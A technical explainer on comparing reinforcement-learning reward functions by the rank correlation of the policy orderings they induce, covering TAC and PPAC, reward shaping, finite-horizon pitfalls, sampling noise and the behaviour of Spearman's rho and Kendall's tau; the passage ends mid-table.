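# Comparing reward functions by the rank correlation of the policy orderings they induce

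## How a reward function ranks policies, and why compare the rankings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. Engineers write some reward functions by hand. Algorithms fit others to demonstrations of good behaviour or to people's choices between pairs of recorded attempts. In both cases, someone has to judge whether the reward function captures the task.

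One way to judge a reward function is to rank a collection of behaviours by the reward each would earn and compare that ranking with one that people already trust. Two recent methods turn this comparison into a score. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), and *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC).

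The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment. At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s′). A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of a policy leaves behind a trajectory, the record of its states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

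G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 delayed by two steps adds 8.1 to the return. The starting state, the environment and often the policy itself are random, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The policy's value, J(π), is its expected return, which is the average over all possible runs.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a toy driving task. A safe trip has return 10, staying parked has return 0, and a crash has return −50. A policy that completes the trip nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has value 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The reward function therefore ranks safe driving first, this risky policy second, staying parked third and crashing last.

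A policy's value is a single real number, so every reward function ranks all the policies in an environment, including policies that nobody has ever written down or trained. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this ranking the ordering of policies. It can contain ties. For example, a reward of zero everywhere gives every policy the same value. The ordering depends on the environment and the discount factor γ as well as on the reward function. For example, an immediate reward of 9 is worth more than a reward of 10 two steps later at γ = 0.9, but less at γ = 0.99, where the later reward contributes about 9.8.

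### Training a policy and watching it

Engineers usually check a candidate reward function by training a policy to maximise it, running that policy, and examining what it does. This tests only the top of the policy ordering. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this check the rollout method, where a rollout is one run of a policy.

Training a separate policy on every candidate reward function takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues consider the amount prohibitive for large language models trained on human feedback, or wherever there are many candidates to compare. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also rejects the method because its tasks are long and have continuous states, which makes training any policy computationally demanding and finding the optimal one infeasible. Muslimani and colleagues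 raise the less obvious problem that an engineer who keeps adjusting a reward until the trained agent behaves well may end up with one that works only for that learning algorithm or environment configuration.

The method also makes errors in both directions. A good reward looks bad when training fails. Wang and colleagues list brittle algorithms, badly chosen settings, and the randomness of training as the usual causes of such failures. The engineer sees only a poor policy and cannot tell whether the reward or the training was at fault.

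The opposite error is harder to notice. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C, and a user who prefers A to B and B to C. The agent has instead learned a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. In the test it goes to A, as the user wants, and the reward passes. When the agent is then deployed where it can't reach A, it goes to C, the state the user likes least. The test missed the error because it showed only which state the learned reward ranks first.

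Their second example uses a three-by-three grid and two reward functions, Path and Cliff. On a dry floor, where every move goes where the agent intends, the two have the same optimal policy. On a slippery floor, their optimal policies differ. The best policy under Cliff takes the top row and incurs a penalty of 1, because an agent in the middle row could slip into a penalty of 4. Someone who tested both rewards only on the dry floor could wrongly conclude that they were equivalent.

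Gleave and colleagues also found learned rewards that worked for the policies trained alongside them but failed for new ones. In a maze task they used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward function and a policy together from demonstrations. Policies trained on the true reward earned an average return of −5.19, and the two policies trained alongside the learned rewards did about as well, at −5.43 and −5.05. New policies trained from scratch on the two finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. A direct comparison also put both learned rewards far from the true reward, so bad luck in training is an unlikely explanation. Gleave and colleagues think the rewards were reasonable on the moves the first policies made and wrong on others. Training new policies did expose the fault, which is a point in favour of the rollout method, but only because those policies went where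 the old ones had not. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from preferences, concludes more generally that a policy's return cannot distinguish a reward that has recovered what a teacher wants from one that only correlates with it on the states the policy visits.

### When two reward functions give the same ordering

Comparing two reward functions number by number can also mislead, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows with two examples. Multiplying any reward function R by 100 leaves the ordering of policies unchanged, yet the straight-line distance between R and 100R is 99 times the size of R. For a tiny positive number ε, the distance between εR and −εR is only 2ε times the size of R, yet the two functions rank policies in exactly opposite orders (unless R ties every policy).

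Correlating the rewards state by state removes the problem of scale, but *LEMUR* warns that the correlation can be high even when the order of whole behaviours is wrong. This matters because training optimises whole behaviours.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly which differences between two reward functions leave the ordering of policies unchanged. In a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable and the discount is fixed, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ order all policies identically if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

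- **Positive scaling.** R₂ = c · R₁ for some c > 0. All values grow or shrink by the same factor, J₂ = c · J₁.

- **Potential shaping.** R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state. The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Along a trajectory these terms cancel in pairs. The +γΦ(s₁) from the first step meets the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line, until only −Φ(s₀) remains, the potential of the starting state. Every policy's value shifts by the same constant, provided that all policies start from the same distribution of states and the trajectories run on without end.

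- **Redistribution over next states.** R₁ and R₂ may pay differently for different outcomes of an action so long as the average is the same: E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)] for every s and a, with S′ drawn from the environment's own transition probabilities. If an action leads to each of two states half the time, paying 4 and 0 is equivalent to paying 2 and 2, or 10 and −6. Rewards on transitions that never happen can be anything at all. Values do not change.

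Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to k/(γ − 1) in every state.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential shaping, the oldest of these results, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a safe way to give a learning agent hints. If an agent gets a bonus for every step towards a goal and no penalty for steps away, it can go in circles and collect the bonus forever. Potential shaping prevents this because, without discounting, the bonuses and penalties around any loop sum to zero. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping is the only additive bonus guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal.

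That the three changes preserve the ordering is easy to check, as above. The surprising half of the theorem is that nothing else does, and the reason is geometric. Count how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the average reward for that state and action:

J(π) = Σ d(s, a) · R̄(s, a)

Each policy is then a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Policies of equal value lie on parallel hyperplanes perpendicular to that direction. Skalse and Abate prove that the points fill a solid region of the smallest flat space that contains them all. Two reward functions that order every point alike must therefore divide this region into the same hyperplanes, ranked in the same order, so J₂ = a · J₁ + b with a > 0. Scaling the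 reward gives a, and a potential on the starting states gives b. Counting dimensions then shows that, once the values are equal, any remaining difference between the reward functions comes from shaping and redistribution.

An ordering of all policies thus determines every policy's value, not just its rank, up to a choice of unit and zero point. Skalse and Abate note that reward functions with the same ordering have the same optimal policies, but that sharing optimal policies does not guarantee the same ordering. The user and the agent, for example, agreed on A but disagreed about B and C.

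The theorem holds for one environment at a time. Scaling and shaping do not depend on the transition probabilities, so they still preserve the ranking of policies if the environment changes. Redistribution does depend on them, so the same change in reward can alter the ranking in another environment. For example, the rewards of 10 and −6 average 2 when the two outcomes are equally likely, but 8.4 when the first has probability 0.9.

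### The comparison in four steps

No one can list every policy, so the practical methods work with a finite sample of the ordering.

1. Choose a ranked set, a finite collection of policies or of recorded trajectories.
2. Score each member with the candidate reward. For a trajectory the score is its return, and for a policy it is the average return over a number of runs.
3. Obtain a reference ordering of the same set, from people's judgements, from a known reward function, or from demonstrations by an expert.
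4. Compute a rank correlation between the two orderings. The coefficient is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The fourth step uses only the order of the policies, so multiplying the candidate reward by 100 doesn't change the result. Other distances compare the reward functions directly, after removing scale and shaping, but they require a known true reward to measure from.

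In the four-driver example, if a candidate reward gave the parked car a return of 5 instead of 0, safe driving would still rank first. A well-trained agent would therefore drive safely, and the rollout method would reveal no problem. Comparing the rankings would show that the candidate orders five of the six pairs of policies correctly but puts the parked car above the risky driver. This matters for an agent that never becomes a perfect driver, since it would earn a higher return by staying parked than by driving riskily. Muslimani and colleagues argue that the lower ranks also matter because in many applications the agent learns while it is already at work, so its behaviour before it reaches the optimum counts.

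A finite set of policies can also fail to show that two reward functions order policies differently. Suppose another candidate gives a crash −5 where the reference gives −50. The risky driver then scores 8.5 under the candidate, and all four policies keep their places, so the correlation is perfect. But if we add a driver who crashes twice in ten trips, that policy scores −2 under the reference, below the parked car, and 7 under the candidate, well above it.

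Papers often describe these methods as working "without training", which is true only in the sense that no one trains a policy on the candidate reward. The policies being ranked may have been trained on something else. Wang and colleagues train a chain of policies once from recorded behaviour and reuse it for every candidate. *LEMUR* ranks a population of policies that a multi-objective learning algorithm had already produced. Even so, each further candidate needs only one more round of scoring, whereas the rollout method would need another full training run.

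Comparing rankings doesn't show whether an agent could learn from the candidate reward. A reward given only on arrival and a shaped version of it with hints along the way order policies identically, but current algorithms struggle when rewards are rare. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* explicitly accepts this limitation, because its method is meant to find a reward that ranks trajectories correctly, not one that trains policies well. The method in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) is meant to find rewards that do both. It uses TAC to screen new reward functions for a racing game before any training, on the intuition that a reward that agrees better with past preferences will produce agents that the same judge, a vision-language model, later prefers. In the paper's experiment, the coefficient predicted those later preferences reliably only once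 enough past preferences had been collected.

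## Computing the candidate's ranking of the policies

A policy's value is an average over all its possible runs, so in most environments an evaluator has to estimate it by running the policy many times. Wang and colleagues estimate values for PPAC in five steps.

1. Pick a start state s₀, the same one for every policy in the ranked set.
2. From s₀, run each policy M times and record the states and actions.
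3. Apply the candidate reward to every recorded step to get the return of each run.
4. Average the M returns of each policy.
5. Sort the policies by these averages.

They repeat this for every start state in their data to get one ranking per start state. An evaluator who wants a single ranking can average over many start states to estimate J(π). If the ranked set consists of recorded trajectories, as in the user study by Muslimani and colleagues, the evaluator doesn't need to estimate anything, because each trajectory's return is a sum they can compute exactly.

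The candidate reward is used only in the third step. The policies choose their actions without it, so the same recordings can be used to evaluate every candidate. For example, Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 20 policies and 50 pairs of trajectories, each pair with its own start state. One rollout per policy and start state makes 1,000 runs, and ten make 10,000, however many candidates are compared. The recordings must contain whatever a later candidate might need, such as camera images for a reward computed from images.

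### How many rollouts a ranking needs

Suppose two policies have true values of 10.0 and 10.5 under the candidate, and the returns of each vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5. The average of M runs then has a standard deviation of 5/√M, and the difference between the two averages has one of 5√(2/M). If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the probability of sorting the two policies wrongly is

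P(wrong order) = N(−0.5 / (5√(2/M)))

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10 rollouts each, the order is wrong about 41% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. With 100 rollouts it is wrong 24% of the time, and with 1,000 about 1.3%. The number of rollouts needed grows with the square of the standard deviation divided by the gap, so halving the gap between two policies quadruples the work.

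Sampling error lowers the score of even a perfect candidate. Suppose five policies have mean returns of 10.0, 10.5, 11.0, 11.5 and 12.0, each with a standard deviation of 5. With 10 rollouts per policy, an average of 3.3 of the ten pairs come out in the wrong order. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ordered alike minus the share ordered oppositely, then averages about 0.34, although the candidate's true ranking matches the reference exactly. With 1,000 rollouts per policy, it averages 0.99. An evaluator who sees 0.34 could easily blame the reward function. One check is to resample the stored rollouts many times, recompute tau each time, and see how widely it varies.

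Wang and colleagues pick policies that are roughly evenly spaced in estimated value, which avoids near-ties. Adding policies within the same range makes the gaps smaller, so a longer ranking needs more rollouts per policy.

Two reward functions that order all policies identically can still need very different numbers of rollouts to estimate that ordering reliably. If an action leads to each of two states half the time, rewards of 10 and −6 for reaching them have the same average as rewards of 2 and 2, but they add a random swing of 8 up or down to every run that takes the action once. If the other rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation of the total reward rises to 9.4, and the chance of misordering the first two policies after 1,000 rollouts rises from 1.3% to about 12%.

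Ranking recorded trajectories avoids this noise, but the result still depends on which trajectories are in the set. Muslimani and colleagues measured this effect in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world where an agent looks for food and water. They computed TAC for 54 reward functions on a set of 1,200 trajectories and on smaller sets, then correlated the two lists of scores. Over 50 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.83 for sets of 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. The standard deviation for sets of 12 was 0.105, so some did noticeably worse than the average. Twelve trajectories were therefore enough to tell good rewards from bad ones in this domain, but less reliable for choosing between two rewards with similar scores.

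### Ranking from logged data

When a bad policy would do harm, as in a hospital or on a live website, the evaluator may be unable to run the policies and have only a log of what another policy did. Estimating a policy's value from such a log is called off-policy evaluation. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) divides the existing methods into three families. For comparing rewards, the important difference between them is how much work each new candidate reward adds.

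Importance sampling weights each logged run by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that made the log. These weights do not depend on the reward, so every candidate can share them. However, their variance grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the new policy is twice as likely to take the logged action at each of 10 steps, that run gets a weight of 1,024. At 50 steps the weight is about 10¹⁵, and one run can dominate the estimate. The method also requires knowing or estimating the logging policy's action probabilities.

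A second approach, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a neural network to predict the return that a policy will earn after each action in each state. The network learns from the candidate's rewards, so each combination of policy and candidate needs a separately trained network. Ranking 20 policies under 100 candidates therefore requires training 2,000 networks, which brings back much of the computation that ranking was meant to avoid.

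Density-ratio methods estimate how often the new policy would visit each state-action pair relative to how often that pair appears in the log. Multiplying each logged reward by this ratio and averaging gives the policy's value, up to a constant factor. The ratio doesn't depend on the reward, so one estimate per policy can be reused for every candidate, as stored rollouts can. Yang and colleagues prefer these methods partly because the same ratios work for any function of the reward.

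Another option is to learn a model of the environment from the log and run the policies inside it. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this can fail. A controller keeps a ball near a target line and pushes less as the ball gets closer to it. In the controller's log, larger pushes are followed by lower positions, although a larger push moves the ball higher. A model fitted to the log in the ordinary way predicted that a larger push would leave the ball lower. Such a model could reverse the ranking of two policies that push differently from the controller.

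The accuracy of off-policy rankings depends mostly on how much the policies differ from the logged behaviour. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found rank correlations with the true values above 0.9 on most tasks for policies trained to stay close to that behaviour. For policies trained without that constraint, the correlation on the hardest group of tasks was quite low. This is a problem for comparing reward functions, because a useful set of policies should include many kinds of behaviour. Researchers still use rank correlation to evaluate newer estimators. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) compares its method with six others partly by Spearman correlation over ten policies of varying ability.

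Yang and colleagues also argue against ranking policies by a single value estimate for each. They estimate a distribution of plausible values for each policy and choose the ranking that does best on average over draws from these distributions. Someone evaluating a reward function could compute the rank correlation on many such draws to see whether a low score reflects the candidate or too little logged data.

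### Shaping and the start states

A good score should not change when someone rewrites a reward function without changing how it ranks policies. Multiplying the reward function by a positive constant leaves the score unchanged, however few or short the runs are.

Potential shaping needs more care. Its terms still cancel in pairs along a run, but after T steps two are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the conditions under which the first term disappears: the run must go on forever, γ must be below 1, and Φ must be bounded. Shaping then lowers a policy's value by the average potential of its start states. For two policies A and B, the gap between their values becomes

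J′(A) − J′(B) = J(A) − J(B) − (E_A[Φ(s₀)] − E_B[Φ(s₀)])

where E_A and E_B are averages over the start states of A and B. If both policies start from the same distribution of states, the bracket is zero for every possible Φ and the order is safe.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the start distributions differ, some potential reverses the order. To construct one, they assign the same positive potential to every state in which A starts more often than B, and zero to all other states. The positive potential must be large enough to overcome A's lead. Suppose A always starts in one state and has value 10, while B always starts in another and has value 8. A potential of 3 on A's start state lowers A's value to 7, which puts B first.

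TAC is therefore immune to all shaping, over infinite runs, exactly when the two members of every compared pair share a start distribution. Recorded trajectories can fail this condition even when they come from the same policy, because two runs can begin in different states, and shaping can then change their order. Muslimani and colleagues therefore fixed the start cell when they collected their trajectories. PPAC meets the condition because it ranks the policies separately from each start state. An evaluator who averages over random start states should use the same list of states for every policy, since otherwise the average potentials will differ by chance.

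The evaluator's discount factor also has to match the one used in shaping. If a designer shapes a reward with γ = 0.99 and an evaluator adds up the rewards without discounting, the potentials no longer cancel. Each intermediate state adds −1% of its potential to the total, so policies that spend longer in states of high potential lose value.

### What remains when a run ends

Recorded runs are finite, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the shaped return. Hungry-Thirsty has no natural end, but Muslimani and colleagues stop each run after 200 steps. At the discount factor of 0.99 they use in training, γ²⁰⁰ is about 0.13, so about 13% of the last state's potential remains. Suppose two runs from the same start have unshaped returns of 5.0 and 4.0, and end in states with potentials of 0 and 10. Shaping raises the second run's return by 1.34 relative to the first, which puts the second run ahead. The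 proofs for TAC assume infinite runs, so they do not rule out this change in order.

Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, worked out how long the runs must be. If potentials lie between 0 and Φ_max and rewards between 0 and R_max, runs of H steps preserve the infinite-horizon ordering whenever

γᴴ (Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ)) < the smallest gap between two policies' values

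The first term in the bracket bounds the leftover potential, and the second bounds the rewards that the evaluator misses because the run stopped. With γ = 0.99, potentials up to 10, rewards up to 1 and a smallest gap of 0.5, the runs must last at least 537 steps. Canonaco and colleagues call the condition very restrictive, since it has to cover every pair of policies, and the gaps among all possible policies can be arbitrarily small. The condition is easier to use for a finite ranked set, where the smallest gap between untied policies is fixed and positive.

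They also prove that tasks with a single goal are an exception. If the only reward comes on reaching the goal, and the goal has the highest potential, the ordering stays the same for all policies that reach it within the time limit. The discounted goal reward and the leftover potential shrink by the same factor with each extra step, so both rank these policies in the same order. Policies that miss the goal all earn zero and should tie, but the leftover potential ranks them by where they stop.

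When a run ends because the task is over, the usual remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step removes the potential added by the previous step, but no later step can remove the potential added by the last one. The reward's designer has to apply this rule, and an evaluator who receives only the finished function may not know whether the designer did.

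### How an added constant can reverse a ranking

Adding the same constant c to every reward looks even more harmless than shaping. Over an infinite run it adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, as Muslimani and colleagues show, and no policies change places. Over T steps it adds

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or cT without discounting

If all runs have the same length, as in Hungry-Thirsty, this is still the same amount for every policy. If the lengths differ, a positive constant favours long runs and a negative one favours short runs.

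Consider a candidate reward of +0.1 at every step, regardless of state or action. One policy reaches the goal in 10 steps and another in 50, and the reference ordering ranks the faster one higher. Without discounting, the candidate gives the fast policy a return of 1 and the slow policy a return of 5, so it ranks them in the wrong order. A candidate reward of −0.1 per step gives returns of −1 and −5 and ranks them correctly. If the policies in the ranked set differ only in speed, the first candidate has a rank correlation of −1 with the reference and the second has +1, even though neither contains any information about the task.

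The score of +1 is partly deserved. A small penalty per step is a common way to encourage an agent to finish quickly, and it works when reaching the goal is the only way to end a run. But if a crash also ends the run, the same reward ranks a quick crash above a slow success. This problem would not show up in a ranked set without quick crashes.

Wang and colleagues claim in a proposition that neither shaping nor an added constant changes PPAC, with no condition on the length of runs. This is true for exact infinite-horizon values, which they use to define preferences between policies. But they estimate values by adding up rewards over finite runs that may differ in length, and they allow γ to equal 1. The example above therefore contradicts the claim for the score as they compute it. So does their grid-world test, in which a constant reward scored −0.94. If added constants made no difference,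 that reward would behave like a reward of zero, which ties every policy and leaves Spearman's rho undefined. A positive constant would produce such a score if the better policies finished sooner.

The paper's evidence on shaping is less clear. On DoorKey, that grid-world task, PPAC gave the ground-truth reward and a shaped version of it the same score, 0.98. For two variants of PPAC that generate the ranked policies differently, shaping raised one score from 0.83 to 0.91 and lowered the other from 0.94 to 0.91. On HalfCheetah, shaping changed none of the three scores. DoorKey runs end when the agent reaches the goal, while HalfCheetah runs normally all have the same length, so leftover potentials are a plausible cause of the DoorKey changes. Sampling noise could also explain them if each reward had its own rollouts.

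The problem arises in practice because learned rewards often include an arbitrary constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that adding a constant to the learned function leaves its fit to people's preferences unchanged, but can change which policies are optimal when runs vary in length. In imitation learning, the sign of the reward can depend on the choice of formula. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes two common formulas for turning a classifier's estimate of how expert-like an action looks into a reward. One is always positive and can teach an agent to loop forever instead of finishing, and the other is always negative. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to expose this bias. In both tasks, the agent can either end the run early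 or keep moving between two states until time runs out, but every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

One repair is to treat each finished run as if it continued in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, and to keep adding the candidate's reward for that state. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) uses this idea in training and learns an explicit reward for the absorbing state. When policies are ranked, a constant c added to the reward at every step, including those in the absorbing state, then adds c/(1 − γ) to every run, whatever its length. The repair also removes the leftover potential. If the absorbing state has potential p, each further step adds (γ − 1)p before discounting, and the discounted sum from step T onwards is −γᵀp, which cancels the leftover. Without discounting,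 the evaluator can instead extend all runs to a common length, so that the constant adds the same total to each run and every finished run has the same leftover potential p.

The repair works only if the candidate assigns a reward to the absorbing state, and many reward functions do not. Filling in zero treats being finished as worth nothing, so any positive step reward becomes a reason to delay finishing and any negative one a reason to finish sooner. Zero is also wrong for runs cut off by a time limit, because those agents had not finished. The evaluator needs to run them for longer or estimate the reward the policy would have received after the cutoff.

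## Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau on policy rankings

PPAC compares the candidate's ranking with the reference using Spearman's rho (ρ), and TAC uses a version of Kendall's tau (τ), which counts ranking mistakes differently.

### Both coefficients by hand

In one example, the reference ranks five policies A, B, C, D, E from best to worst. The candidate gives the same order except that it swaps C and D.

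| Policy | Reference rank | Candidate rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. When neither ranking has ties, this simplifies to

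ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of policies. Here Σd² is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Kendall's tau works with pairs of policies. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same policy ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five policies form ten pairs, and only the swapped pair is discordant, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A PPAC of 0.9 and a TAC of 0.8 can therefore result from the same mistake.

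Rho can also be written in terms of pairs. Without ties, Σd² is twice the sum, over all discordant pairs, of the number of places between the two policies in the reference ranking. Rho therefore penalises a reversed pair more when the two policies are far apart, whereas tau penalises every reversed pair equally. A candidate that moves A from first place to last reverses four pairs, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4 places apart, giving ρ = 0 and τ = 0.2. A candidate that ranks the policies C, B, A, E, D also reverses four pairs, but they are only 1, 1, 1 and 2 places apart, so τ is still 0.2 while ρ is 0.5. Both coefficients give a swap of the best two policies the same score as a swap of the worst two.

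### What Pearson correlation adds

The Pearson correlation of the raw values also depends on the size of the gaps between policies. For example, a reference reward function might assign 10, 9, 8 and 7 to four driving policies that vary in skill, and −50 to a fifth that always crashes. If a candidate assigns them 7, 8, 9, 10 and −50, it reverses the order of the first four, yet the Pearson correlation is 0.996 because the crashing policy's value is so far from the others. Rho is 0 and tau is −0.2.

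Machine translation researchers face a similar choice when they judge automatic quality metrics by their agreement with human raters. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, show that one extreme point can raise the Pearson correlation of a noisy metric to 0.99 while tau is only 0.82. They recommend reporting both Pearson and Kendall when the order and a linear match matter. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares rankings of robot policies in simulation and in the real world. It reports Pearson, Spearman and a measure that weights each ranking error by the gap in real-world performance.

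Pearson correlation can also reveal a disagreement that the ranks miss. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that if two reward functions order every possible policy alike, their values lie on a straight line, so the Pearson correlation is exactly 1 on any set of policies with different values. In the driving example where the candidate gave a crash −5 instead of −50, rho and tau are both 1 on the original four policies, but the Pearson correlation is 0.86. The two rewards must therefore rank some other policy differently, as they did the driver who crashes twice in ten trips. This check needs accurate values under both rewards, so it doesn't work when the reference is only a ranking.

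### Tau and pairwise accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model trained on human preferences by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred item a higher reward. Tau measures the same thing on a different scale. Without ties, every pair is either right or wrong, so tau is the accuracy minus the error rate:

τ = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1

The candidate that swapped C and D has an accuracy of 90% and a tau of 0.8. Random guessing has an accuracy of 50% and a tau of 0 on average. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) use the same conversion in *Rewarding DINO*, a method for predicting robot rewards from images, to interpret a tau of 0.5 as 75% of pairs in the right order. They call these consecutive pairs, but their formula covers all pairs.

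*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) tested whether the choice of coefficient matters for language models. It scored reward models by accuracy, rho and tau on five responses to each prompt, then measured how well each score predicted the performance of a language model optimised against the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the best of n responses, the correlations with performance were 0.656 for accuracy, 0.664 for rho and 0.665 for tau. Without ties, accuracy is a linear function of tau, so the two should predict equally well. The gap of 0.009 between them must therefore come from ties or random sampling, and the gap between rho and tau is only 0.001.

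A newer coefficient, Chatterjee's ξ, did slightly better in the same test, at 0.677. It is a poor choice for comparing reward functions because it measures whether one ranking predicts the other, even if the order is reversed. Under Wen and colleagues' formula, five policies score 0.5 whether their order is correct or exactly reversed.

### Ties

Many candidate rewards give several policies the same value. A reward paid only at the goal, for example, gives zero to every policy that never gets there. TAC uses tau-b, the version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties. Muslimani and colleagues write it as

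τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P and Q are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the candidate, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the reference. Pairs tied in both rankings don't appear in the formula, so two identical rankings with some ties still score 1. SciPy's *kendalltau*, a function in a widely used Python library, computes tau-b by default. Without ties the result is the same as for the simpler formula.

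Suppose that A and B always reach the goal and C, D and E never do. A reward of 1 at the goal, without discounting, then ties A with B and also ties the other three. It orders six pairs correctly, none wrongly, and leaves four tied:

τ_b = 6 / √(10 × 6) = 0.77

For rho, tied policies each get the average of the places they occupy, so the candidate's ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 4, 4 and 4. Their Pearson correlation with 1 to 5 is 0.87. The Σd² shortcut is no longer exact when there are ties. The candidate never reverses the reference's order for any pair, so its accuracy is 100% if the evaluator drops tied pairs, but 60% if ties count as errors.

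Tau-b also gives no credit for reproducing a tie in the reference. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six items, four of which the human raters consider equal. One metric reproduces all those ties but swaps the remaining two items, so it gets 14 of 15 pairs right. Another gives all six items different scores, so it orders the nine untied pairs correctly but breaks the six ties. Their tau-b scores are 0.78 and 0.77, but their accuracies are 93% and 60% when correctly predicted ties count.

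That accuracy, by contrast, penalises any scorer that rarely produces exact ties. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, which they choose to maximise agreement with the raters. For policies, a natural threshold is the sampling error of the estimated values. An evaluator should fix it in advance, since tuning it for each candidate would raise the measured accuracy.

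A reference with many ties can make a learned reward look worse than it is. Krack and colleagues trained their model on opening a drawer and tested it on closing one, where the true reward is nearly all-or-nothing. Tau over the steps of each run fell from 0.82 to 0.47, but on expert runs it fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. They attribute the larger drop to runs by a random policy, where the true reward was almost always zero while the model's predictions varied.

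If a candidate gives every policy the same value, neither coefficient is defined. The ranks have a standard deviation of zero, so rho is zero divided by zero, as is tau-b. SciPy issues a warning and returns NaN. The *spearman_correlation* function in the chemistry library scikit-fingerprints returns 1.0 by default for constant inputs.

Rounding error can also give different ranks to policies that should tie. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 comes to 0.6, so two policies that collect the same rewards in a different order can get different ranks. Rank coefficients count this difference like any other. Some code also assigns ranks by sorting the policies and numbering them. If the policies are already listed in the reference order and the sort leaves tied items where they are, a constant reward scores a perfect 1, or −1 if the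 code numbers them in reverse. Both errors are worth checking for whenever an uninformative reward gets an extreme score. Rounding the values before ranking them and giving tied policies their average rank prevents both.

### How many policies to rank

With two policies, rho and tau can only be 1 or −1, unless the policies tie. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, TAC compared preferred with rejected behaviour and gave every candidate either 1 or −1. They see this as a weakness of pairwise preferences. However, any rank correlation would be this coarse with only two items to rank, and TAC can use longer rankings when they are available.

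A useless reward is also more likely to get a good score by chance when there are fewer policies. Five policies have 120 possible orders. One matches the reference exactly (rho = 1), and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours (rho = 0.9). A reward that ordered the policies at random would therefore have a 5 in 120 chance, or 4.2%, of reaching a rho of at least 0.9. The last two columns below give the lowest scores that a random ordering reaches at most 5% of the time.

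| Policies | Pairs | Possible values of tau | Chance of a perfect match | Rho needed | Tau needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% | none | none |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 17% | none | none |
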